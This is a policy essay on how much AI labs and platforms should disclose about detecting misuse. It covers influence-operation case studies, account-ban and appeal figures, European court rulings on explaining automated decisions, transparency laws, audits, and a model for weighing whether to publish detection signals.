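| From September 2022 | Sent readers through backup domains, with names such as "t-onlinr" for the German site t-online |
| From late October 2022 | Sent readers through subdomains of a website-building service |
| From the end of 2022 | Used unrelated, probably hijacked domains, including a site for power-washer reviews |
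| By April 2024 | Stopped posting links and broke up words, as in "U. kr. ai. n. e" |
| Mid-2024 | Resumed some links, hidden behind adverts about recipes or the dangers of wine |
| By February 2025 | Posted pictures with a few words and no links |
| Early 2026 | Stopped for more than a month, then resumed and ran smaller, separate campaigns alongside |

Meta published the domains as it blocked them, more than 2,000 by August 2023 and about 6,000 a year later. The operators seem to have stopped using links on Facebook because Facebook blocked them. If publication had been the main reason, they should have changed their methods everywhere, because every platform could read the list. But Meta reported that they kept using their old methods elsewhere and continued to update the copied sites. Many of the sites stayed online for months or years after researchers had exposed them.

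Meta has an interest in this account, which reflects well on its enforcement, and it admits that it sees little of what happens on other platforms. The cause of the first change is also unclear, because Meta blocked the domains and published its findings within the same few weeks. The domains may have lasted because other platforms and hosting companies ignored Meta's list, so the operators had no need to replace them. In that case, publication did Meta little harm because it had little effect.

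Enforcement made the campaign less effective. The first copies of news sites were fairly convincing, but the later adverts were barely legible and real users mocked them as Russian propaganda. The operators kept going, and in 2026 Meta removed a network linked to the Social Design Agency that had 10 Facebook accounts, 7 pages and 4 Instagram accounts. The network still used chains of redirects and showed its sites only to visitors from chosen countries. Meta had described both methods publicly in 2023 and 2024, but they still helped it recognise the agency's work.

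### Reports or bans?

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives a rare view of how operators study a platform. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The team used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills in the US and to edit its internal work reports.

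One of these reports was about Facebook. The team had analysed the site's groups, advertising tools, recommendations and abuse-reporting system. It planned to create believable characters who posted about daily life, and to make its accounts' interactions look natural. It also kept backup accounts in case Facebook closed the main ones, and separated the accounts' activity to hide their coordination from Facebook.

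OpenAI does not explain where the team learned this. The team could have read Meta's reports, but operators can already tell from the name "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" that Facebook looks for coordination, and Meta could hardly keep that secret while enforcing a rule against such behaviour. The team could also have learned from its own bans or bought advice. LT Media, the firm behind the campaign against Qatar, advertised help with avoiding detection.

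Other cases show that operators learn both from takedowns themselves and from public information. After Meta removed a network in Benin that used real people's accounts to run pages posing as French, the operators switched to fake and hijacked accounts and hid their location. They did this before Meta published its report on the network, although someone else had already written about part of the operation. Russian military hackers searched for public information about their own tools after attacking Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016. A scam group that was probably in Nigeria pointed ChatGPT to a platform's terms of service and asked it to check whether a planned advert complied.

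The clearest sign that a group reacted to publication comes from Stop News, a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to produce propaganda for Africa and the UK. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, found that the group's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI reported on the operation. OpenAI saw the same decline in the group's image requests. But OpenAI had banned the group's accounts, and the operators were experimenting with other companies' video tools, so the reports may not have caused the whole decline.

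It is also unclear whether the Chinese team's precautions worked. The posts OpenAI traced were on X, and OpenAI does not say whether Facebook found any of the team's accounts. The precautions did not hide the team from OpenAI, because the team had uploaded its plans to ChatGPT.

### When exposure becomes advertising

Publication can also help an operation by making it look important. In 2024, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that it had received hacked files from the Social Design Agency, which was part of the Doppelganger operation, according to Jurecic, Rid and Patja (2024). Thomas Rid, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, examined the files for *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024), an article in Foreign Affairs, and found that the agency cited Western reports about its campaign as proof of success.

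The agency works for paying clients, who may be easier to impress than the foreign public. Nimmo and colleagues had warned a year earlier that such firms have an incentive to exaggerate their results to clients. But the same report called Doppelganger the "largest and most aggressively persistent" Russian influence operation that Meta had seen since 2017. A contractor could quote that line and leave out the next part, which describes how little the campaign achieved.

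Some operators try to exploit being exposed. Shortly before the 2018 US midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency lost about 100 Instagram accounts. It then claimed that these were only a small part of its network and that it had already decided the elections. Most people who noticed the claim ridiculed it, but a more plausible claim could damage trust in an election even if the operation had reached nobody.

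The agency behind Doppelganger would still have had reports to cite if Meta had kept quiet, because the research groups EU DisinfoLab and DFRLab published their own findings at the same time. If nobody had published, the agency's clients would have had only its own account of its success. Instead of withholding a report, a company can publish evidence of how far an operation spread and avoid superlatives that make it sound powerful.

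Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed a standard way to do this in 2020. The scale has six categories, based on evidence that outside researchers can observe:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat its material |
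| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

Nimmo later joined OpenAI, which uses the scale in its threat reports. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned Category One to a second Chinese campaign, which criticised American tariffs and technology policy. The posts had attracted almost no visible response and had not spread beyond X.

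Outsiders can correct a mistaken rating. OpenAI originally put Stop News in Category Three, mainly because the operation seemed to have partnerships with several British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had apparently exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without their administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered its rating. Follower counts can also mislead. The fake youth movement in Ghana had about 880,000 Instagram followers, but most were outside the country, which suggested to Meta that the operators had bought them.

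The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can measure influence only by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the operation. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues came closer to this in a 2023 study in Nature Communications. They linked a survey of American Twitter users to posts that could have appeared in their feeds in 2016 from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study is better evidence than a contractor's claims about its own success or view counts, but it does not rule out an effect, because people's exposure was not random.

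The scale also works poorly for operations that do not seek a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* cites a commercial service that Anthropic exposed in 2025, which used Claude to run fake political personas for clients. Anthropic said at the time such operations needed new measures because they try to build relationships and become part of a community. A persona that wins the trust of 50 local activists could matter a great deal and still be in Category One.

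## What are flagged users and the public entitled to know?

Social media platforms largely decided for themselves what to publish about their takedowns, and AI labs still do. So far, the case for publishing has rested on catching attackers. But labs also ban honest customers by mistake and ask the public to believe accusations it cannot check. Both the customers and the public have a claim to information, even if releasing it doesn't help catch anyone. Courts and legislators have faced the same conflict between disclosure and secrecy over welfare fraud, taxes, banking and taxi apps. In three well-known European disputes, judges rejected complete secrecy but did not require anyone to publish a full detection rule.

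### Customers banned by mistake

Suppose the payroll lab's card rule also flags the honest call centre from the earlier example, which has 38 employees and three company cards. The lab bans the accounts and writes that they "violated our policies". The manager doesn't know whether the problem was a prompt, a payment or a location, and can only reply that nobody did anything wrong, which a fraudster would also say. If the lab says it suspects one phishing group of running all 38 accounts, the manager can send proof that the company exists and employs 38 people. Fraudsters given the same reason would learn that the lab links accounts, but not how.

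The Santa Clara Principles, published in May 2018 by a coalition of organisations, advocates and academics, set minimum standards for such cases. Internet platforms should publish how many posts and accounts they remove, tell each affected user why, and offer a proper appeal. The second edition, from 2021, allows exceptions to individual notice, such as for spam, phishing or malware, if the company's rules state them clearly. With such a rule, the payroll lab could ban real phishers without explanation. But it also mistakes the call centre for a phishing group, so the same exception would deny an explanation to wrongly banned users, who most need one.

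AI labs promise less than the principles recommend. OpenAI says it "may" notify users of the details and reasons when it acts against them. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three broad grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and violating its terms of service. Banned users can appeal through a form, but the call centre's manager could not tell from any of these grounds what to disprove.

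Giving users precise reasons for bans could help a group with hundreds of accounts work out the detection rule, because the group would get a new explanation with every ban. A public report does not carry this risk because it describes a case only once. A lab can reduce the risk by telling users what it suspects them of doing while withholding the signal that raised the suspicion. It can also give more detail to customers who prove their identity, which the call centre can do more easily than the payroll group.

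Appeals cannot reveal every kind of mistake, because each user sees only their own ban. If the card rule mostly flags small firms in countries where prepaid cards are common, no single firm will notice the pattern. The lab might not notice either, since the rule does not use country as a criterion. A signal such as a Chinese time zone, which Claude Code's hidden marker used, makes the unequal effect easier to see, but only for people who know the signal exists.

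### Ban and appeal figures

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) contains the latest figures, while *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) cover 2024 and early 2025. No AI Lockout, a campaign for better appeals, reproduces the figures for the second half of 2025.

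| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and overturned bans rose almost 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain either increase. The counts may not be fully comparable, because the 2025 page mentions only violations of the usage policy, while the 2026 page also mentions the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The rise in successful appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously.

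The figures also reveal little about the true error rate. Users appealed only about 3.5 percent of the account bans made in early 2026. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes. If users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, it made about 1.2 million. Many of the accounts without appeals probably belonged to fraud networks, which would make the second figure far too high.

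A lab could estimate its rate of mistaken bans much better by drawing 1,000 bans at random and having staff who did not make the original decisions review them. If they found 20 mistakes, the error rate would be about 2 percent, with a margin of roughly one percentage point. Publishing this result would reveal nothing about the signals used for detection. The sample would also include people who never appealed, perhaps because they didn't understand the accusation.

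OpenAI publishes less about bans. Its *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports, but none for bans or appeals. The company reports on complaints from users in the EU separately, in spreadsheets that EU law requires.

### SyRI and the Dutch welfare state

Governments have argued in court that disclosing a detection rule would help cheats. The Dutch government made this argument about SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a system it used to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. SyRI could combine 17 categories of data, including people's work, taxes, property and housing. It gave points for risk indicators, and more for rarer ones. If a case's score passed a fixed cut-off and an analyst found it worth investigating, the ministry filed a risk report on the person. The ministry could keep the report for two years and did not have to tell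 the person.

Civil society groups sued, and the government refused to disclose the indicators or the risk model, even to the judges, because citizens could then adjust their conduct. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing records, not a system that learned by itself. The judges said that without the model they could not tell whether this was true.

In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court found that the law behind SyRI, the government's fraud-detection system, violated the right to private life and had no binding effect. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was important enough to justify some intrusion into private life, and nobody disputed the government's estimate of 153 million euros in social security fraud. But they saw little chance for people to defend themselves against a risk report. They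 also saw a risk that SyRI would make biased links, for example based on low socio-economic status or an immigrant background, because it could process large amounts of data and used risk profiles. They could not tell whether the government had dealt with this risk without insight into the model. An internal check for false alarms did not satisfy them because the final selection was secret too.

The Hague District Court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of safeguards that would make up for it, so its ruling is narrower than a ban on secret rules. It declined to order the government to hand over the risk models, citing a separate administrative procedure for such requests. Its other objections included the amount of data and the absence of an independent review before each project. The government might have been able to keep the model from the public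 if it had let an independent body inspect it.

The right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights mainly binds governments, so a customer could not use the SyRI ruling directly against an AI lab. European data protection law, the GDPR, does bind companies.

### Drivers flagged as fraudsters

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber's software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and Uber said two employees then made the final decision. Three of the drivers received no specific details. When the drivers asked how the decision was made, Uber replied that its anti-fraud methods were trade secrets and that disclosing them could help people get around them.

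The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had violated this right for three of four drivers who had lost their accounts. The court treated those three decisions as fully automated because Uber had not shown how its employees had influenced them. The fourth driver had spoken with Uber in person before losing the account, so the court accepted that a human had really been involved and rejected this driver's request for information.

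On the same day, the court decided a similar case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose drivers wanted to know about its "fraud probability score", among other things. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court required information complete enough for a driver to understand the decision or challenge it. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Uber and Ola rulings, the legal scholar Metikoš (2023) explains that companies must disclose, at an aggregate level, which factors they considered and how much each counted. They can withhold some information to protect trade secrets, but the court found a complete refusal neither necessary nor proportionate.

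Even then, Uber did not give the drivers enough information. In October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber had again argued that it needed to protect trade secrets, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reports.

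If the payroll lab had to meet the same standard, it might tell a banned user that shared payment cards counted heavily and working hours somewhat less. That would be a level 4 disclosure, though it omits the thresholds. The payroll group could ask for the same information. But the GDPR lets a company demand proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking, and fraudsters who opened accounts under false names have good reason not to provide it.

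### A credit score and a ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked how the firm had reached this result. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain, and a court confirmed that the firm had not explained enough. When the customer tried to enforce that ruling, a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what counted as a sufficient explanation and what should happen if it contained trade secrets.

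In February 2025, the EU court ruled that a company has to explain, in terms people can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company might instead tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A country cannot adopt a general rule that trade secrets always override the right to an explanation.

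Telling people what different data would have changed the decision works better for credit than for fraud. A customer who learns that paying off a loan would have helped can pay it off, which probably makes her a better risk. The payroll group would learn that four accounts per card would not have been flagged, and could stay within that limit while continuing the fraud. A lab therefore has a reason to use the confidential route when an explanation would reveal a threshold, but it would have to persuade an authority that the danger was real in that case.

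### Do these rights apply to AI bans?

The duty to explain applies to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a chatbot account is a minor nuisance for some people but could end a freelance programmer's livelihood, so courts would have to decide which losses are significant enough. Only individuals have the right to an explanation, so the call centre could not use it in its own name, although an employee with a personal account might.

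A lab can avoid this duty by involving people in its bans, as Uber did with the fourth driver. Metikoš criticises the Amsterdam court for this limit, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The Austrian data protection authority had read the right more broadly in 2020. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a user banned after careful human review may learn less than one banned by a machine, even though both need to know what they are accused of.

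Involving a person in every ban also looks difficult, because Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. At five minutes per account, that would take about 650 reviewers working eight hours every day. The real workload may be much smaller, since staff can review a network of thousands of accounts as one case. Anthropic does not publish how many of its bans were fully automatic, though that number would help users understand their rights without revealing anything useful to attackers.

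### Where the law protects secrecy

American law gives much more weight to the danger that people will evade detection. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but exemption 7(E) lets agencies withhold techniques and procedures for law enforcement investigations. They can also withhold investigators' guidelines if disclosure could reasonably be expected to "risk circumvention of the law". Courts disagree about whether that condition also applies to techniques. They generally do not protect a technique the public already knows, and they can inspect withheld documents in private to check an agency's claim.

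Exemption 7(E) applies to government records and gives a lab no right to refuse information. Its distinction between known and unknown techniques would still be a sensible way to sort many of a lab's signals. An agency would struggle to keep secret that it compares payment cards, because fraudsters expect that, but it could probably withhold how many matches trigger an investigation.

US tax law specifically allows the Treasury to withhold the standards it uses to select tax returns for audit if it determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publicly acknowledges that it scores returns by computer and selects some at random, but it keeps the scoring formula secret.

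Outsiders found racial bias in IRS audits even though the formula for selecting taxpayers was secret, but they needed access to confidential records. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and where people lived. Publishing the formula alone would not have revealed the difference, because it did not refer to race and somebody had to compare the results for different groups. A lab looking for bias in its bans would also need both the rule and the outcomes.

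Banking has the strictest rule. An American bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the authorities must not tell the people involved, since they might move the money or destroy evidence. But the authorities do publish general warning signs. In November 2024, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network listed signs that a customer might be using AI-generated images to pass an identity check, such as using a third-party webcam plugin during a live check. Both banks and fraudsters could read the list, but it didn't identify the customers that banks had reported.

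A lab could publish general signs of phishing networks while saying nothing to a particular network during an investigation. The reason for silence weakens after a ban, because the user then knows the lab has acted. Banks keep similar secrets, but examiners check their reporting systems. A lab that withholds its signals usually has no comparable supervisor, so its customers have to trust it more than they have to trust their bank.

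### What current rules require of AI labs

Several recent laws and a voluntary code are meant to give the public some information without exposing every safeguard. They mostly concern online content moderation or the most serious dangers of advanced AI, so they only partly cover ordinary misuse of a chatbot.

| Rule | What a covered AI lab must provide | What it may keep from the public | Does it reach misuse signals? |
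|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Regular figures on moderation, indicators of the accuracy and error rate of automated tools, and reasons to restricted users | Detailed rules and thresholds, which the reports need not contain | Yes, in general terms, for services within its scope |
| California's SB 53 | A framework for catastrophic risks, a report on each new frontier model, and notice of critical incidents to the state | Details that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Only as part of managing catastrophic risks |
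| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework, and notice of critical incidents to the state within 72 hours | Trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, among others | Only as part of managing the gravest risks |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A safety framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive business information | Only for systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks |

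The Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to the rights in the Santa Clara Principles. A company that stores users' content must normally give a user a clear and specific reason when it restricts their content or account for breaking the law or its terms. The reason must include the facts the company relied on, the rule the user broke, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal. It must be precise enough for the user to appeal effectively, but the company does not have to reveal its detection thresholds. The requirement does not apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a spammer with hundreds of fake accounts would probably not be owed a reason.

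Companies must also describe their automated tools and report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". For 2024, OpenAI responded in part by reporting that a new moderation model did 42 percent better than the old one on an internal test. The test score combined the share of flagged items that broke the rules with the share of rule-breaking items that the model flagged. OpenAI did not give the old score, so readers cannot calculate the new one. It could have risen from 0.50 to 0.71, for example, or from 0.65 to 0.92. Readers could not tell from either score how many users lost accounts by mistake.

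OpenAI added that trained staff typically review violations that may lead to an account's termination, and that a person reviews appeals. The EU has since introduced a standard template, which should make such reports easier to compare across companies, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*. However, a vague error measure will still be uninformative in a common format unless the companies also measure the same thing.

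It is still uncertain how much of a chatbot the DSA covers. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes both ChatGPT's chat function and its web search. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai and notes that the reporting template does not always suit such a service. In addition, the right to reasons concerns restrictions based on information a user provided, which describes a ban for an abusive prompt better than a ban for sharing a payment card.

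The largest services have further duties. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the risks of the service, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. It is still unclear whether these duties cover the chat function. Anthropic reported that in the six months to October 2025 it was well below the threshold for such a designation, which is 45 million monthly users.

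The DSA expressly allows a very large service to remove details from its published risk assessments and audit reports if they would create significant vulnerabilities in its security. The company must send regulators the complete versions and explain the cuts. The law also provides for independent bodies to settle disputes between users and platforms, but these bodies do not necessarily take cases about chatbots. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six services whose account suspensions the centre can review, all of them social media.

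SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead address catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines roughly as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they manage such risks. The payroll fraud is far below that level, and the handful of break-ins by GTG-1002 are too, based on the published facts. Neither law requires a lab to publish a threat report about either case or explain a ban to a user.

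California's rule on redactions would still work well in a threat report. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. When the payroll lab discloses that it is withholding one account signal, it could also explain why and preserve the evidence for later inspection.

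The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, helps labs comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and the most serious risks, including attacks with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A lab that signs the chapter describes its safeguards to the AI Office, and these can include monitoring what users ask a model to do. The public summary may omit details that would weaken the safeguards if published. The code therefore gives a regulator some insight into how a lab detects grave misuse, but it does not entitle a banned user to anything.

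### Confidential audits

The SyRI judges wanted safeguards to make up for secrecy, the EU court sent disputed trade secrets to an authority, and the DSA requires unredacted reports to go to regulators. All three let someone other than the lab examine information that the public cannot see. For a detection signal, an outside reviewer can determine whether the evidence supports the bans and whether the rule also catches many innocent people, which threat reports usually leave unclear.

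An auditor of the payroll lab could start by checking the lab's description of the 38 banned accounts against the payment records and conversations. The auditor could then draw a random sample of all bans under the card rule, including the call centre's, and count the mistakes. To look for bias, the auditor would compare mistakes across countries, languages and types of customer. The public report would give the sample size, the error rate and any large differences between groups, but would keep the card limit confidential.

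Independence is harder to secure, because the lab chooses and pays the auditor. To address this, the DSA excludes firms that sold the company other related services in the previous year, forbids fees that depend on the result, and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years. It also requires the company to give the auditor access to all relevant data. Even so, an auditor who hopes for next year's contract may avoid an embarrassing conclusion, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has happened when the key evidence is confidential.

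Giving access to researchers who do not depend on the lab for pay can reduce this problem. Under the DSA, approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks and how well a very large service reduces them. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate Google's AI summaries. A company can object if access would create significant security vulnerabilities, but it must then propose another way to provide suitable data. For example, it could let researchers count bans by country on the company's computers without showing them the payment records.

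Anyone who sees a signal could still leak it, and an auditor's office that held several labs' rules would attract attackers. An auditor can avoid much of this danger by working on the lab's systems and taking away only the results. A reviewer of an individual complaint may not need the general rule. To decide whether the call centre was a phishing group, the reviewer needs its company records, its 38 accounts and the emails its employees wrote.

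## How can a lab decide what to reveal, signal by signal?

An auditor can examine a signal in confidence, but the lab must still decide what to tell everyone else. The payroll lab has to decide separately whether to publish the domain, the card pattern and the classifier's threshold, because each disclosure would help and harm different people. The lab can use a rough calculation to settle the easy cases and find out which facts matter most in the others.

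### Counting what each choice would catch

The following model is a simplified illustration, and all its numbers are invented. It values a signal by the number of abusive accounts and attacks that defenders catch with it:

value = (*v* + *w*) × *L*

Here *v* is the number the lab catches per day, *w* is the number other defenders catch per day, and *L* is the signal's useful life in days. If the lab withholds the signal, *w* is zero, but *L* is usually longer. Publishing therefore beats withholding when

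(*v* + *w*) / *v* > life if withheld / life if published

In other words, publication has to multiply the daily catch by more than it divides the signal's life.

| Signal | Choice | *v* | *w* | Life in days | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern only the lab can see | Withhold | 10 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| | Publish | 10 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| A pattern other labs also see | Withhold | 10 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
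| | Publish | 10 | 40 | 20 | 1,000 |
| | Share with chosen defenders | 10 | 25 | 120 | 4,200 |
| A banned actor's domain | Withhold | 0 | 0 | Any | 0 |
| | Publish | 0 | 40 | 5 | 200 |

The first pattern might be the order in which fraudsters open the lab's own settings pages. No other company can observe this, so the lab should withhold it. The second resembles the payroll group's shared cards. Publishing it would multiply daily detections by five but cut the time the signal remains useful to a tenth. Restricted sharing works much better because it reaches most of the defenders who can use the pattern and keeps it from attackers for longer. The lab has already banned the group and no longer needs the domain to detect it, so it loses nothing by publishing the domain.

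### How long would the secret last?

The result for the second pattern depends heavily on the 200-day figure. If attackers would learn the pattern within 60 days anyway, withholding it is worth only 600, compared with 1,000 for publishing it. The two choices are worth the same at 100 days. In the 60-day case, restricted sharing would still be best if the pattern lasted the full 60 days (35 × 60 = 2,100), but a lab that cannot arrange restricted sharing should publish.

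The lab will have to estimate these lifetimes itself, since researchers have measured them mainly for network addresses, domains and files. It could record when each account pattern starts to catch fewer people, and whether the decline follows a wave of bans, a leak or a report.

The model also assumes that a signal works perfectly until it suddenly stops, but some attackers never adapt. Suppose a fifth of them keep using the second pattern after the lab publishes it. Publishing would then catch 1,000 in the first 20 days and 1,800 in the next 180, for a total of 2,800, compared with 2,000 from withholding. Publishing catches more than withholding if over about 11 percent of attackers fail to adapt. Publishing the first pattern would still catch fewer than withholding it, because no other defender can use it.

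Timing also affects the total, which would rise to 4,500 if the lab shared the second pattern privately for 100 days and then published it. To do this, the lab would have to notice that the secret was about to expire.

### What the numbers leave out

A lab that loses a signal can sometimes build another. If the lab publishes the second pattern, it loses ten catches a day from day 20 to day 200, or 1,800 in all. If a replacement is ready by day 50, the lab loses only 300, fewer than the 800 that other defenders gain. But building a replacement takes staff time, and the lab may not find one that works as well.

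In the model, a fake dating profile counts as much as an attempt to make a virus more dangerous. A lab could weight each catch by the harm it prevents, but for rare and catastrophic misuse that estimate would be little more than a guess. It may be wiser to withhold a signal that protects against such misuse, even if publishing it would catch thousands more fraudsters.

Some of the flagged accounts may also belong to honest customers. If one in 20 accounts flagged by the second pattern does, other labs would flag about 150 honest customers over 120 days under restricted sharing. Some might lose their accounts at several companies at once. A lab that shares a pattern should therefore tell recipients how often the pattern flags honest customers and ask them to investigate before banning anyone.

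Finally, the model doesn't count the benefit of letting the public check the lab's claims, so it favours withholding the first pattern even if that pattern is the only evidence for an accusation against a named company. In such a case, the lab should either make a more cautious accusation or let an independent auditor examine the evidence.

### Slingshot and harm to other investigations

Publication can also disrupt an operation the publisher knows nothing about. In March 2018, the Russian security company Kaspersky described Slingshot, spying software that had been active since at least 2012. Kaspersky's *The Slingshot APT FAQ* (2018) reports around 100 known victims, mostly in Kenya and Yemen, some of them infected through MikroTik routers. Kaspersky did not name a country behind the software but noted that text in the code suggested English speakers.

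Eleven days after the announcement, CyberScoop's *Kaspersky's 'Slingshot' report burned an ISIS-focused intelligence operation* reported that Slingshot was an American military programme. Current and former US intelligence officials said it spied on members of ISIS and al-Qaeda, often through computers in internet cafés. They feared that losing it could endanger soldiers' lives. One former official said the US had probably already abandoned some of the programme's infrastructure.

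The officials were anonymous, and the agencies declined to comment. Kaspersky was suing the US government at the time over a ban on its products. CyberScoop's sources disagreed about what the company knew. A person close to Kaspersky said its researchers may have suspected the US or a close ally but could not have been sure from technical evidence. A senior US official found it hard to believe they did not know.

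Kaspersky might have published even if it had been certain. Eugene Kaspersky, its chief executive, told Motherboard that the company's only rule was to detect and report all malware, whatever its origin or purpose. CyberScoop quoted him defending the Slingshot report on similar grounds.

Such a rule spares researchers a judgement they are badly placed to make. In *The ethics and perils of APT research*, Guerrero-Saade (2016), then at Kaspersky, points out that spies may use the same malware against extremists and opposition politicians. Researchers can see that a target is a journalist or a businesswoman, but not whether a government has a good reason to watch that person. A fixed rule also protects a company from the suspicion that it shields one country's hackers. Its disadvantage is that the company must expose operations even when doing so may cause more harm than good.

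Besides publishing everything or staying silent, Kaspersky could have reported its findings only to MikroTik. It did give MikroTik the findings, and said that the company's management program no longer downloaded files from routers, which was how the attackers had spread. A private report alone could have closed that route, but users would have had less reason to install the update, and victims would not have learned that somebody had spied on them.

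The police may be watching payroll-check.example to find out who runs it, and the group could delete everything once an AI lab names the site. Careto, an espionage group also called the Mask, shut down its operation within about four hours of a public post, according to Dennesen and Siedlarz. The lab should ask the police and other affected labs whether publication would interfere with their work, and set a short deadline for objections so that an agency cannot delay the report indefinitely. If a government's own hackers may be involved, the lab also has to consider whether asking would warn them.

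### Questions to ask, in order

Guerrero-Saade explains why a company needs a deliberate procedure for such decisions. Security companies that investigate state hackers gather and analyse information much as intelligence agencies do. An agency then decides who should receive the results and what to leave out, but companies mostly leave this to their sales, marketing and public relations departments. Guerrero-Saade wanted companies to appoint a strategist with the authority to decide. He expected this to end public reports altogether. That would go too far for an AI lab, because his main concern was the danger of angering powerful spy agencies, and most of a lab's cases do not involve them.

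Dennesen and Siedlarz ended their talk on hacking groups with questions for anyone thinking of exposing such a group. In *Heartbleed*, Daniel (2014) listed similar questions for the US government to ask before keeping a software flaw secret. The list below adapts both sets of questions to a lab's detection signals. Possible danger to people comes early in the list because a lab should not accept it in order to ban more accounts.

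1. Who could use the information, and for what? Dennesen and Siedlarz ask what effect the publisher wants to have on the attacker and how exposure would help or hurt victims. In *Threat intelligence brokerage revisited*, Guerrero-Saade also asks whom such research should serve. If nobody could act on a signal or use it to check a claim, the lab can keep it.
2. Could publication endanger somebody or disrupt another investigation? If so, the lab should delay or remove the dangerous detail before considering the rest.
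3. How soon would attackers learn the signal anyway? Daniel asks how likely it is that someone else will discover a flaw. For a lab, the answer depends on how cheaply attackers can test the detector and how many people know how it works.
4. How would these particular attackers respond? Dennesen and Siedlarz consider a group's skill, its determination to reach specific targets, and the changes it might make to its timing, targets, resources and methods.
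5. What would the lab lose, and could it replace the signal? Daniel asks whether the government could get the same intelligence another way, or use a flaw briefly before disclosing it. A lab can likewise ask whether another signal catches the same people, and whether a short delay would be enough to finish an investigation.
6. Would a smaller audience provide most of the benefit? If only three other labs can search for a pattern, the lab should send it to them.
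7. What do flagged users and the public need to know? Users need enough information to challenge a ban, and the public needs some way to test serious accusations.
8. What is the lowest level of detail that would serve these purposes, and when will the lab reconsider? The lab should record its reasons and set a date for review.

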